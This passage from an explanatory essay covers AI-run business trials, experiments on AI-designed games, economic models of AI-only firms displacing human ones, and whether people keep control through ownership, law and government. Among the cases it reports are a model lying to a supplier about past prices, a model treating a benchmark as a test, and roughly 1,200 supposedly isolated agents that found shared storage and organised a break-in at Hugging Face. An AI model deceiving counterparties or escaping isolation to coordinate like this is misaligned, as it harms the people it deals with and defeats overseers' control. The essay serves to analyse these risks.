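The simulation also has no courts, and a bad reputation does little harm. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had paid its previous distributor about a fifth less than it really had. In another run it quoted invented prices, and the supplier matched them. Real suppliers might ask to see an invoice, warn other suppliers or sue. Some models may therefore earn more in Vending-Bench than they could with the same methods in a real market.

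Other models may do worse because they recognize the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a simulation. The model recalled details from the benchmark's research paper, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Its low score in the simulation did not mean that it was worse at selling to real people. A few weeks later, it made 11 of the 12 sales in Andon Labs' trial with real money.

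CEO-Bench, another simulation, does make the AI find customers. According to The Decoder, each model runs an imaginary software company that starts with a million dollars and no customers. After 500 simulated days, only three models had more money than they started with.

### People and AI in the same market

None of these trials made AI compete directly with people. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did so in *Creative destruction* by creating a small market for computer games, with 1,025 American participants and more than 1,600 games. People working with AI designed some of the games, and AI alone designed others.

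In Study 1, 296 people each designed three games with the help of an AI coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8). They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Pong, and had three rounds of instructions to the agent to improve it. For the AI-only games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same agent a single paragraph of instructions. Because the same agent coded every game, the experiment compared human ideas with AI ideas. Sonnet could not test or revise its games, which put it at a disadvantage.

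Each participant then acted as a customer, trying another participant's games and any that an AI had designed during that other participant's session. They stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a new game instead of the basic one for at least a minute. A randomly drawn price determined whether they bought it, so they had no reason to give a false figure. They offered an average of $0.47 for the AI-designed games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones.

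Professionals did somewhat better than amateurs but also lost to the AI. The professionals in Study 2 were 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators. In Study 3, a separate group of 549 people valued games made by the amateurs, the professionals and the AI. Offers for the professionals' games were 0.16 standard deviations lower than for the AI's, a small but statistically significant gap. Customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. The best human games did not stand out either, though one might expect hundreds of designers to produce a few exceptional ones.

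Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI may simply have had more ideas. Its instructions averaged 235 words per game, compared with 89 for professionals and 60 for amateurs.

The designers were overconfident about how their games would compare with the AI's. Before watching the AI work, amateurs predicted that their own games would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's proposal. If managers are similarly overconfident, established firms may prepare too late for AI-run rivals, although the experiment suggests that a short demonstration could correct the mistake.

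Telling customers whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference to the AI's advantage, which was 6.0 cents when they knew and 6.8 cents when they did not. Customers who did not know could not guess, giving the AI's games a 59% chance of being human-designed and the human ones 58%.

This is discouraging for firms that hope to survive by advertising human work, as Swiss watchmakers and independent bookshops did. But those businesses' customers were buying from a famous tradition or a familiar local shop, while customers in the experiment knew only that the designer was another participant. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that a closer connection between producers and customers might have more effect than a label.

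The experiment is the best evidence so far that AI can compete with people on product quality. Its authors had no outside funding or competing interests. But the experiment differs greatly from competition between firms. Designing a game took minutes, the market sold only one kind of product, and no price was above a dollar. Nobody had to find customers, pay rent or keep a business running from month to month. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the results to apply to ordinary creative jobs, but are less sure about markets with big stars, such as music and books.

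### Why the real businesses lost money

Some of the losses, such as those from selling stock below cost and from Mona's pointless orders, came from bad judgement that would have hurt a business anywhere. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the pointless orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When old orders dropped out of it, Mona no longer had any record of them. Faults like these look fixable, since losses at the office shop became rare once Claudius could see what it had paid for each item and had to check costs before quoting a price.

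Other losses came from the kind of business the experimenters chose. A human café owner can work unpaid behind the counter during a bad year, but an AI has to pay people for every hour of physical work and pay for its own computing as well. The advantages that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as speed and cheap copying, help little in a café with one counter and ten customers a day. Small shops are therefore close to the hardest place for AI to compete, and their losses are weak evidence of how AI would do in insurance or software.

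High rents, poor locations and the AI's lack of a body cannot explain the online failures. Like the café and Andon Market, the online businesses had too few customers. AI did best where somebody else supplied the customers, as in Anthropic's offices, Vending-Bench and the market for games.

Attracting customers is also hard for new businesses run by people, many of which close early. The trials had no comparison group of human founders, so they cannot show whether the AI did worse than people would have, or by how much.

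The organizations behind these trials choose which ones to run and what to publish, and they have an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the models, and Andon Labs has a platform to promote. Their bias may not always favour success, because funny failures also bring attention to a company that tests AI for safety. Still, Andon Labs' report of 15 losses out of 15, made less than three months after it opened Pion to others, is more credible than a co-founder's praise for his own vending machine.

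The trials are good evidence that in 2026 an AI could not reliably start a business from nothing and make a profit. They are weak evidence about later years, because the models are improving quickly and the worst mistakes of 2025 had become less common by the end of that year.

These results are even weaker evidence about how AI would perform if put in charge of an existing company, because all the businesses were new. Skyfall, an AI company, planned to test this by buying an existing company and having an AI run it. An AI that cannot attract customers might still be able to keep the ones a company already has. If so, AI could be ready to take over managing established firms well before new AI-run firms could drive them out of business.

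## When firms made of AI agents would outcompete human firms

Most of these trials put one or two AI systems in charge of a tiny business. A large company depends on hundreds or thousands of workers coordinating their work, and AI agents would have to do the same to replace it. Imas and colleagues built their model of competing firms around this problem.

In the model, a firm is a group of workers, each either a person or a copy of an AI. The model does not include who owns a firm or makes its decisions. Its AI-only firms have no human workers, which is a stricter condition than being AI-run. The Stockholm café, for example, would not count as AI-only, because people made the coffee.

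### Competence and coordination

Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination, or how well workers build on each other's work, determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. For example, a brilliant programmer who never answers messages has high competence but low coordination.

In the paper's main example, the work requires coding and writing. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skill in each. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a firm of excellent coders who write badly has low competence. Output per worker in a firm of m workers is

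L × exp(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

where y is the workers' average coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term shrinks as the firm grows, provided y is below 1, because everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker peaks where the gain from a slightly larger firm, 1.75/(1 + m)², equals the loss, (1 − y)/(1 + m). The best firm size is therefore

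m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

With y = 0.75, the formula gives six workers. Competence does not appear in it, so raising workers' competence makes a firm more productive but not larger.

### How a human team can beat a better AI

The example has fourteen people. Six coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six writers have the reverse. All twelve have a coordination of 0.75. The other two are coordinators, with a skill of only 1 in both tasks but a coordination of 0.97.

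Six coders working together have a competence of 1.8 and produce 5.0 units each. Replacing three of them with writers brings the average skill in both tasks to 5, which raises competence to 5 and output per worker to 13.8, even though no individual has become more skilled. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". The coordinators would earn 0.70 working alone, less than anyone else, but they earn 2.41 in a team because they make everyone around them more productive.

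Now suppose an AI has a skill of 4 in both tasks and a coordination of 0.78, the human average. It is more than twice as competent as the average person working alone, who scores 1.69. Yet by the same formula, a firm of seven copies produces only about 11.7 units per copy, less than the human team. The copies all have the same strengths, so they cannot make up for each other's weaknesses. The AI would need a skill of about 4.7 to match the human team.

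Tests that compare one AI with one person can therefore make human firms look more vulnerable than they are. But the model includes only one type of AI. A real AI-only firm could combine several types with different strengths, which might make the human advantage smaller than in the example.

### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues describe four regimes of AI capability. "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) at least matches the average person working alone in competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks, but its coordination is no higher than 1. Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1 but does not beat the best people at every task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is better than every person at both tasks and has coordination above 1.

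The table shows how the fourteen people do in each regime. Running one copy of the AI costs 1, and a person who leaves the industry gets 0.25.

| Regime | AI skill in each task | AI coordination | People with jobs | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 14 | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 14 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 14 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
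| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | about 13 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 12 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Firms can sell in a very large market, where buyers take any amount at a steady price, or in a small niche market. Under minimal AGI, AI-only firms with about seven copies each sell in both markets. They push down prices and wages, but everyone keeps a job in the large market.

Supercompetent AI still works best in firms of about seven, but each copy now produces about 35 units. A specialist in a good human team produces 13.8 units, or 39% as much, so they can earn only about 39% of what a copy costs. The specialists move to the niche market, and the coordinators join AI firms, where they earn more than the specialists do.

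Supercooperative AI takes over the large market with a single giant firm. Human-only and mixed firms survive in the niche market, but about half of the coordinators' work disappears. Under ASI, two human firms of six still supply most of the niche market, and neither coordinator has a job.

Human employment holds up well in all four regimes, mainly because the example assumes that people will work for very little. Specialists under ASI earn 94% less than they did before AI. If specialists could earn 0.50 elsewhere, they would leave in every regime except minimal AGI.

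What happens to the coordinators matters most for human control, because their work resembles management. They become the best-paid people in the economy if only AI's skills improve, but they are the first to lose their jobs if AI gets better at coordination.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise what a person can earn elsewhere to 1, equal to the cost of an AI copy, and then follow two paths of AI progress.

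On one path, people and AI work in the same firm. The AI starts with a skill of 3 and a coordination of 0.96. Balanced pairs of human specialists add more skill but less coordination, so the firm employs just enough of them to balance the two. It has about 11 workers, of whom 4.6 are specialists (the model allows fractions). Each small improvement in the AI removes only a few jobs. The number of specialists falls to 2.4 when AI skill reaches 3.15, and to zero when it reaches about 3.30.

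On the other path, people and AI end up in separate firms, and AI skill stays at 4 while AI coordination rises from 0.80. At 0.85, a copy in an AI-only firm produces 13.7 units and a person in a human firm produces 13.8. At 0.86, the copy produces 14.1. Copies and people cost the same, so AI-only firms now produce each unit more cheaply, and every human firm closes. This 2.5% increase in output per copy cuts specialist employment from twelve to zero.

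Whether AI replaces human workers gradually or suddenly depends on how well firms that mix the two perform. If a mixed firm does better than either a human-only or an AI-only firm, the best mix shifts gradually as the AI improves. If it does worse, firms have no reason to keep a mix when they switch from people to AI. An economy can also move from the first situation to the second, in which case human jobs would decline slowly and then drop suddenly.

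The jump is so sharp partly because all the human teams in the example are equally good. If their output varied by 10% in either direction, then by the same formulas the weakest teams would close when AI coordination reached about 0.81, and the strongest would last until about 0.89. Whether this felt sudden would depend on how quickly AI coordination improved from 0.81 to 0.89, and the model doesn't include time.

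### Why a coordination of 1 matters

The next table uses the same AI, with a skill of 4. Human teams produce 13.8 units per worker.

| AI coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Output per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 11.0 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 13.7 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 15.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 18.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 21.6 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 23.0 |
| above 1 | no limit | no limit in a large enough market |

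Below 1, a firm that grows too large becomes less productive, so a growing market fills with many firms of moderate size. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per copy than a smaller one. One firm can therefore undercut the others, and it grows until it runs out of customers. If AI improves further, this firm may need fewer copies, but it will still supply nearly the whole market.

A coordination of 1 is therefore the threshold for concentration. Human firms can disappear long before AI reaches it, as they did at 0.85 in the example. Some human firms can also survive after AI passes it, as they do in the niche market.

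The threshold also limits what governments can achieve by making AI more expensive. If a government required insurance that added 10% to the cost of each copy, AI-only firms would overtake human ones at a coordination of about 0.89 instead of 0.85. An extra cost of more than 67% would protect human firms from this AI if its coordination were 1 or lower. Above 1, no fixed charge per copy would protect them in a large enough market, because each copy's output could grow enough to cover it. A charge on each unit sold would still protect them, since it would not shrink as the firm grew.

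### How well AI agents coordinate now

Imas and colleagues conclude that current AI is well below the threshold. They cite *Swarm scaling* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, which implies that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would produce three to five times as much. For coordination in that range, the example's formula gives a best team size of two to five copies, although the formula's 1.75 is an invented number. Imas and colleagues add that these figures probably understate the economic value of large teams, because a team can also finish sooner.

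A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues found that teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed work over and failed to check results properly. But a single agent might have failed at the same tasks, so the failure rate alone does not show that teamwork was the problem.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave both the same tools, instructions and computing budget, and ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The table shows how the worst and best of four team structures compared with a single agent.

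| Task | Worst team structure | Best team structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +9% |
| Workplace tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Computer commands | −19% | +2% |
| Software engineering | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −39% |

Using a team had almost no effect on average (−0.3%), but the effect varied enormously between tasks. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In the planning game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

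By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams also multiplied errors by 17.2 when agents worked independently, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked their work. Teams with a central checker had an overhead of 285%, compared with 58% for independent agents.

These results come from teams of at most four agents, and the newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study also held the computing budget equal, which is a severe test because a company can buy more computing power. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a team of Claude agents beat a single agent by 90% on Anthropic's internal research test while using 3.75 times as many tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

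Later studies have mostly confirmed that adding agents brings diminishing returns. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as the number of agents grew, while token use grew with the square of that number. The Decoder reports a Stanford study in which a single agent with the same computing budget was nearly always at least as good as a team. Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number has a fixed limit, so adding agents eventually stops helping.

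Larger teams have achieved more, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to teamwork. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, with a swarm of about 10,000 agents. But Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and most to single agents that can work on a problem for longer. Naam (2026) similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents add more speed than ability.

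There are also reasons to expect AI agents to get better at coordinating. Epoch AI argues that developers will train agents to work together instead of only instructing them to. Wilson Lin of the coding company Cursor describes a swarm of agents that built a web browser from scratch, though the browser was far from polished. His team then redesigned the swarm and compared it with the old one on another project, using the same models and the same amount of time. He calls the initial results promising. If he is right, companies could improve coordination without waiting for better models.

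Agents may also coordinate better on some things than on their assigned work. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated, found a storage area they could all use. They turned it into a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages, and organized a break-in by 700 agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated on a large scale but failed as a team on the assigned task, and much of their discussion rested on false beliefs about how the test would be graded.

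If single agents keep improving, AI-only firms may not need much coordination to outcompete human firms. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a later version of Kim and colleagues' study, finds that extra agents rarely help once a single agent is good enough at a task. In Imas and colleagues' example, an AI with average human coordination and a skill above about 4.7 would undercut human teams if each copy of it cost the same as a person. So low coordination makes one giant AI firm unlikely for now, but human firms could still lose to many small ones.

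### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, and Imas and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast. In the model, new firms can enter freely, and active firms just break even. An outsider can propose to replace a whole industry at once, and succeeds if compensation leaves consumers and workers no worse off. Real workers are rarely offered such compensation. A real giant firm might use its size to keep rivals out and raise its prices, but in the model the threat of replacement prevents this. The model also assumes that customers' demand stays the same even when wages collapse.

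Imas and colleagues offer only suggestive evidence for their account. Start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups, as one would expect if AI skill had improved faster than AI coordination. After generative AI arrived, earnings on online platforms fell for freelancers, who work alone and gain little from coordination. But neither fact shows that a threshold exists, because both could also result from AI simply doing some of the work more cheaply.

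Structural inertia would probably make human firms decline more slowly than the model's sudden jump implies. Customers have contracts, and not all of them would switch suppliers to save 1%. Just past the threshold, AI-only firms would grow only slightly faster than human firms, so by the replacement-time formula given earlier, they might need decades to take over. But their coordination could keep improving during that time. If contracts or habits kept human firms going until AI-only firms were 30% cheaper, human firms could then collapse faster than if the decline had begun at the threshold.

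Regulation could limit the size of AI teams as well as raise their cost. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants governments to outlaw large swarms, because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. A limit of ten would prevent giant AI-only firms, but it might do little to help human firms compete. In the example, a firm of ten copies with a skill of 4 and a coordination of 1.04 would produce about 21.6 units per copy, still more than a human team's 13.8.

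Liability would matter most where mistakes are expensive. If a firm had to pay for every error, it would have a strong reason to use the central checking that Kim and colleagues found so costly. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that in one part of a standard test, agents had less than a 25% chance of completing the same task correctly eight times in a row. An agent that succeeds 84% of the time would do about that badly if its failures were independent. A bank that sent one in six payments to the wrong person would soon fail, even if its agents cost very little.

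Physical work would limit the savings. Suppose materials and site labour make up 80% of a builder's costs, and AI can do only the remaining 20%. Even if the AI cost nothing, a rival's total costs would fall by only a fifth, rather than approaching zero as they do in the model when coordination exceeds 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that today's physical tools limit how much research effort can be used productively. Better robots would gradually remove the protection that physical work gives human firms.

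Imas and colleagues themselves expect regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single firm from taking over everything. Their model is more useful for showing which improvements in AI matter than for predicting when human firms will close.

### Institutions that wait for damage

Governments usually restrict a new kind of business after it has hurt somebody. This works well enough when harm builds up slowly, as it does in firms that use both human workers and AI agents. If human employment fell by half, a legislature could still act to protect the remaining jobs.

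Employment figures provide no warning of a sudden threshold. In the example, all twelve specialists keep their jobs as AI coordination rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Their wages fall from 1.14 to 1.00, but a government could easily attribute this to something else. Official figures confirm closures only months later, when there might be few firms left to protect.

To get earlier warning, a government would have to watch costs and capabilities. Imas and colleagues propose that researchers measure how output changes with the number of identical AI copies, and that firms report their spending on AI alongside their payroll. They warn that near a tipping point, an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganize an economy. A legislature could also pass rules in advance that would take effect when, for example, AI-only firms' costs came within 10% of human firms' costs.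 But it would be hard to persuade voters to accept restrictions before anyone had lost a job.

In the model, the damage from waiting is easy to undo, because human firms reappear as soon as AI becomes slightly more expensive. Real teams would have scattered by then, and their members would have taken other jobs or let their skills decline. Waiting would therefore be more dangerous than the model suggests, since a tax that could have kept a human firm open might be far too small to bring it back.

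## Whether people keep control when organizations are replaced or converted

Even if AI-run firms drive out most human-governed ones, people could still own the new firms, sit on their boards, write the laws they work under, choose which to buy from, and vote for the governments that tax them. People would lose control only if these powers also stopped working.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they can no longer shape important goals, challenge decisions or change the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Delegation alone does not qualify, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, a city can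 decide how clean its water should be without knowing how to run the treatment plant.

### Can shareholders dismiss an AI manager?

Ownership looks like the strongest protection for human control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, finds the paper's economic argument unconvincing because some humans will still own capital and earn significant income from it even if wages disappear. Shareholders in an AI-run freight company would collect its profits. If the company did badly, they could elect directors who would replace the AI. That might be easier than firing a human chief executive, who may have a long contract and friends on the board. Owners have kept this power in the small trials so far. Bottleneck Labs, for example, stopped two of its agents when they began bothering strangers.

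In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that owners who insist on using this power will lose to owners who don't. He argues that an AI achieves the most when its owner gives it a goal and leaves it free to gather resources and pursue that goal. Competition would therefore reward owners for supervising less, even if every AI did what its owner had asked.

Shareholders may also be unable to judge an AI manager. They can see that their freight company earned 8% while a rival earned 9%, but they can't tell from profit figures whether the AI took a risk that will ruin the company in five years, or reorganized the company so that nobody else can run it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to encourage as AI grows more reliable.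 This is probably because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to look. Suppose that checking a decision takes $5 worth of effort and the company pays a reward for each mistake found. To make checking worthwhile, the reward has to be $500 if one decision in 100 is wrong, and $50,000 if one in 10,000 is wrong.

If human managers have retired or lost their skills, shareholders would no longer be able to put people back in charge of an AI-run company. They could still replace the AI, but only with another AI system, perhaps a copy of the same model.

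In 1932, long before AI, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means complained that the scattered shareholders of large American companies had little control over the people who ran them. Those companies stayed under human control, partly because their managers were human. A manager who stole from the company could go to prison, and thousands of other people could do the job.

Even if ownership works perfectly, it keeps owners in control, not people in general. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself expects only a small fraction of humans to own significant capital. A commenter on the LessWrong post *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* noted that 7% of American income tax returns include rental income, and that most of those filers could not live on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that ownership of capital and land is already much more concentrated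 than income. If work stopped paying, people who owned nothing would find it much harder to catch up.

### Human directors and companies without members

Company law puts human directors between the shareholders and an AI manager, at least in corporations. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person", meaning a human, so an AI system cannot sit on the board.

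But the same statute lets a board supervise the business instead of running it. A human board could meet four times a year, read the AI manager's summary, and approve whatever it recommended. The law gives directors some reason to do more. It protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts, but it describes these advisers as persons. Directors who relied on an AI alone might therefore not be protected if shareholders sued.

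Limited liability companies have looser rules. In Delaware, another company can manage one. Shawn Bayern's argument, discussed earlier, starts with a founder who sets up a company with herself as its only member and writes an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides. She then resigns. Bayern argued that under some state statutes the agreement could keep the company in existence with no members. The company would own the property and sign the contracts, and the program would in effect control both.

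Courts would probably not accept this, because legislators almost certainly did not intend it. Delaware's statute generally dissolves a company that loses its last member unless someone replaces that member. A founder determined to get around this rule could try a state with a weaker one, or have two companies own each other.

Several states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing AI as a person. These laws would stop an AI from owning a house in its own name, but not from running a company that owns one, because the company is already a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers.

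Even the Ohio bill could fail in practice if companies hired people to sign off on an AI's decisions. Mowshowitz expects many people to accept such work. He also doubts the value of human overseers who do not understand the decisions they review and could lose their jobs for slowing things down. The law is probably better at making some human answerable for an AI-run company than at ensuring that this person knows what the company is doing.

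### Why firms might automate away their own customers

Consumers influence firms through what they buy, and most of them pay for it out of wages. Firms therefore have a reason to limit automation, because they lose sales if people lose the wages they spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model to show why competing firms would not stop automating in time, even if all of them foresaw this problem.

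In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom are also their workers. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to give to AI, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. It also costs the whole industry some sales, because the worker who did the task now has less to spend. This loss is

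ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's product, and η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits.

The firm that automates keeps the entire saving s, but with N firms it bears only 1/N of the lost sales ℓ. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where k measures how quickly automation gets harder. The firms' combined profit would be highest at a share of only (s − ℓ)/k. The table applies these formulas to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values: AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30% of lost wages.

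| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Workers' income, compared with no automation | Extra profit per firm, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 76% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| 7 | 65% | 55% | 27% |
| Very many | 70% | 51% | 0% |

A single firm stops automating at 35% because it bears all the lost sales itself. With seven firms, workers lose much more income and owners gain much less from automation. With very many firms, the extra profit disappears. No firm can improve matters by holding back, because it would lose the savings and still suffer from its competitors' layoffs. An agreement among them would also fail, since each firm would profit from breaking it.

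A basic income paid to everyone would help people live, but in this model it would not slow automation, because it does not change how much a firm saves by automating the next task. A tax on profits would not slow it either. A tax on each automated task would, and with seven firms it would need to be 30% of the wage. Retraining would also help. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little rather than too much.

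Workers who lost their jobs in earlier waves of displacement usually suffered large and lasting losses of income. But the most distinctive prediction of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is that profits will fall while firms lay off large numbers of workers. They describe this as a weakness in the economy and acknowledge that it would take faster and wider displacement than has happened so far for profits to fall this way.

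### When the same firms might keep their workers

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, start from the same link between wages and sales but reach a less gloomy result. They model service firms in one region, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm can keep a full team of specialists, which costs the same in good and bad times, or replace some or all of them with AI that it pays for by the job. An automated firm keeps less of each dollar of sales than a fully staffed one and sends more to an AI supplier outside the region, so that money does not come back as local spending.

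This invented example follows their equations. Each firm sells $200,000 of services if all firms keep their teams, and $150,000 if all of them automate. A full team costs $100,000. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 90% of its sales, while a fully automated firm keeps 30%.

| One firm's profit | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | $80,000 | $35,000 |
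| It automates | $60,000 | $45,000 |

A firm does best to keep its team if the others keep theirs, and to automate if they automate. Either situation can therefore last, though every firm earns nearly twice as much when they all keep their teams. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, a firm's best choice does not depend on what the others do, so there is only one outcome.

This difference affects how long a policy must last. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax is needed for as long as displaced workers earn less than before. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary payment from automated firms to firms that keep their teams is enough, because once the teams are back, firms keep them without help. The payment is similar to the credits that carmakers trade under California's electric vehicle rules. Expectations also matter in this model, because firms reorganize at different times.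 From the same starting point, firms may rebuild their teams if they expect the local market to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink.

The two models also differ on local ownership. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, owners who spend their profits on the industry's product reduce the problem. In *The Reverse Big Push*, local ownership can make the trap possible in more situations, because fees for AI still leave the region and the lost income reduces local spending further.

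Neither model has been fitted to data on layoffs. Banerjee and Wang's model is also harder to apply to the whole world, because fees that leave one region become income in another. Their hopeful result depends on human teams keeping a large enough advantage. That advantage shrinks as AI working alone improves, and an economy can tip into automation even though the better outcome is still possible.

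People own and manage every firm in both models, yet they still end up with a result they would all like to avoid. Human control of each firm is therefore not enough to give people control of the economy. A government could correct the problem in either model, so much depends on whether governments would still act for their citizens.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People who do a government's work can refuse to do it. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need human police and soldiers, who may disobey orders or stand aside during an uprising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that automated armies and bureaucracies could free a dictator from this dependence. A regime could also make loyalty permanent by repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with copies of one loyal model. No state has automated its security forces far enough to test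 this.

Money may matter as much as force. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed productive taxpayers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need neither. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Kulveit and colleagues think that paying everyone an income from AI profits would not solve this problem and might deepen it, because citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

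Oil-rich countries are the usual comparison. Political scientists call them rentier states when the government gets most of its income from resources, taxes people lightly, and uses the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have also spent much of their oil money on health care, schools and public jobs for citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, is therefore wrong to claim that most citizens of these two countries, like those of Venezuela, live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. Saudi and Omani citizens do have little say in how they are governed, so their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little control over decisions.

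It is also unclear whether oil causes this lack of political influence. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries as far back as 1800 and compared each with its own past. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the concern with AI would be a government that captured most of the profits from it.

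Norway gives some reason for optimism, because it was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969 and it still is. But Norway never stopped needing its people, who do nearly all the country's other work and pay taxes on it. Oil can replace a government's tax revenue, while AI might also replace its workers and soldiers, so Norway's experience is only partial evidence that people would keep control.

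Mowshowitz agrees with most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but doubts that taxes are the main reason governments listen to citizens. He recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax, and those people could still vote. In his view, governments listen to people mainly because of what they could do if ignored, such as strike, rebel or stop turning up for work. If so, citizens would lose influence when governments stopped needing their labour, even if citizens still paid taxes.

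### Votes, and public bodies that keep their names

*How to Count AIs* responds to the fear that people will be disempowered by arguing that they will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could tax AI-run companies and give the money to workers who lose their jobs. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, because an AI may not want leisure and so would not work less when taxed.

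These powers would remain in law, but voters and politicians might find them hard to use. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. An elected minister could then reject a proposal only after asking another AI to explain it. People's votes could also count for less if AI systems gained political rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that giving each copy of an AI one vote would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest. The state laws against AI personhood help prevent this, as long as legislators keep them.

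People could easily miss the conversion of a public body. Imagine an agency that pays disability benefits. At first an AI recommends decisions and officials check them. The officials come to accept nearly all its recommendations, so the agency employs fewer officials. Later it also uses AI to hear appeals. The agency still has its name, director and budget, so a count of agency closures like Lewis's would not include it.

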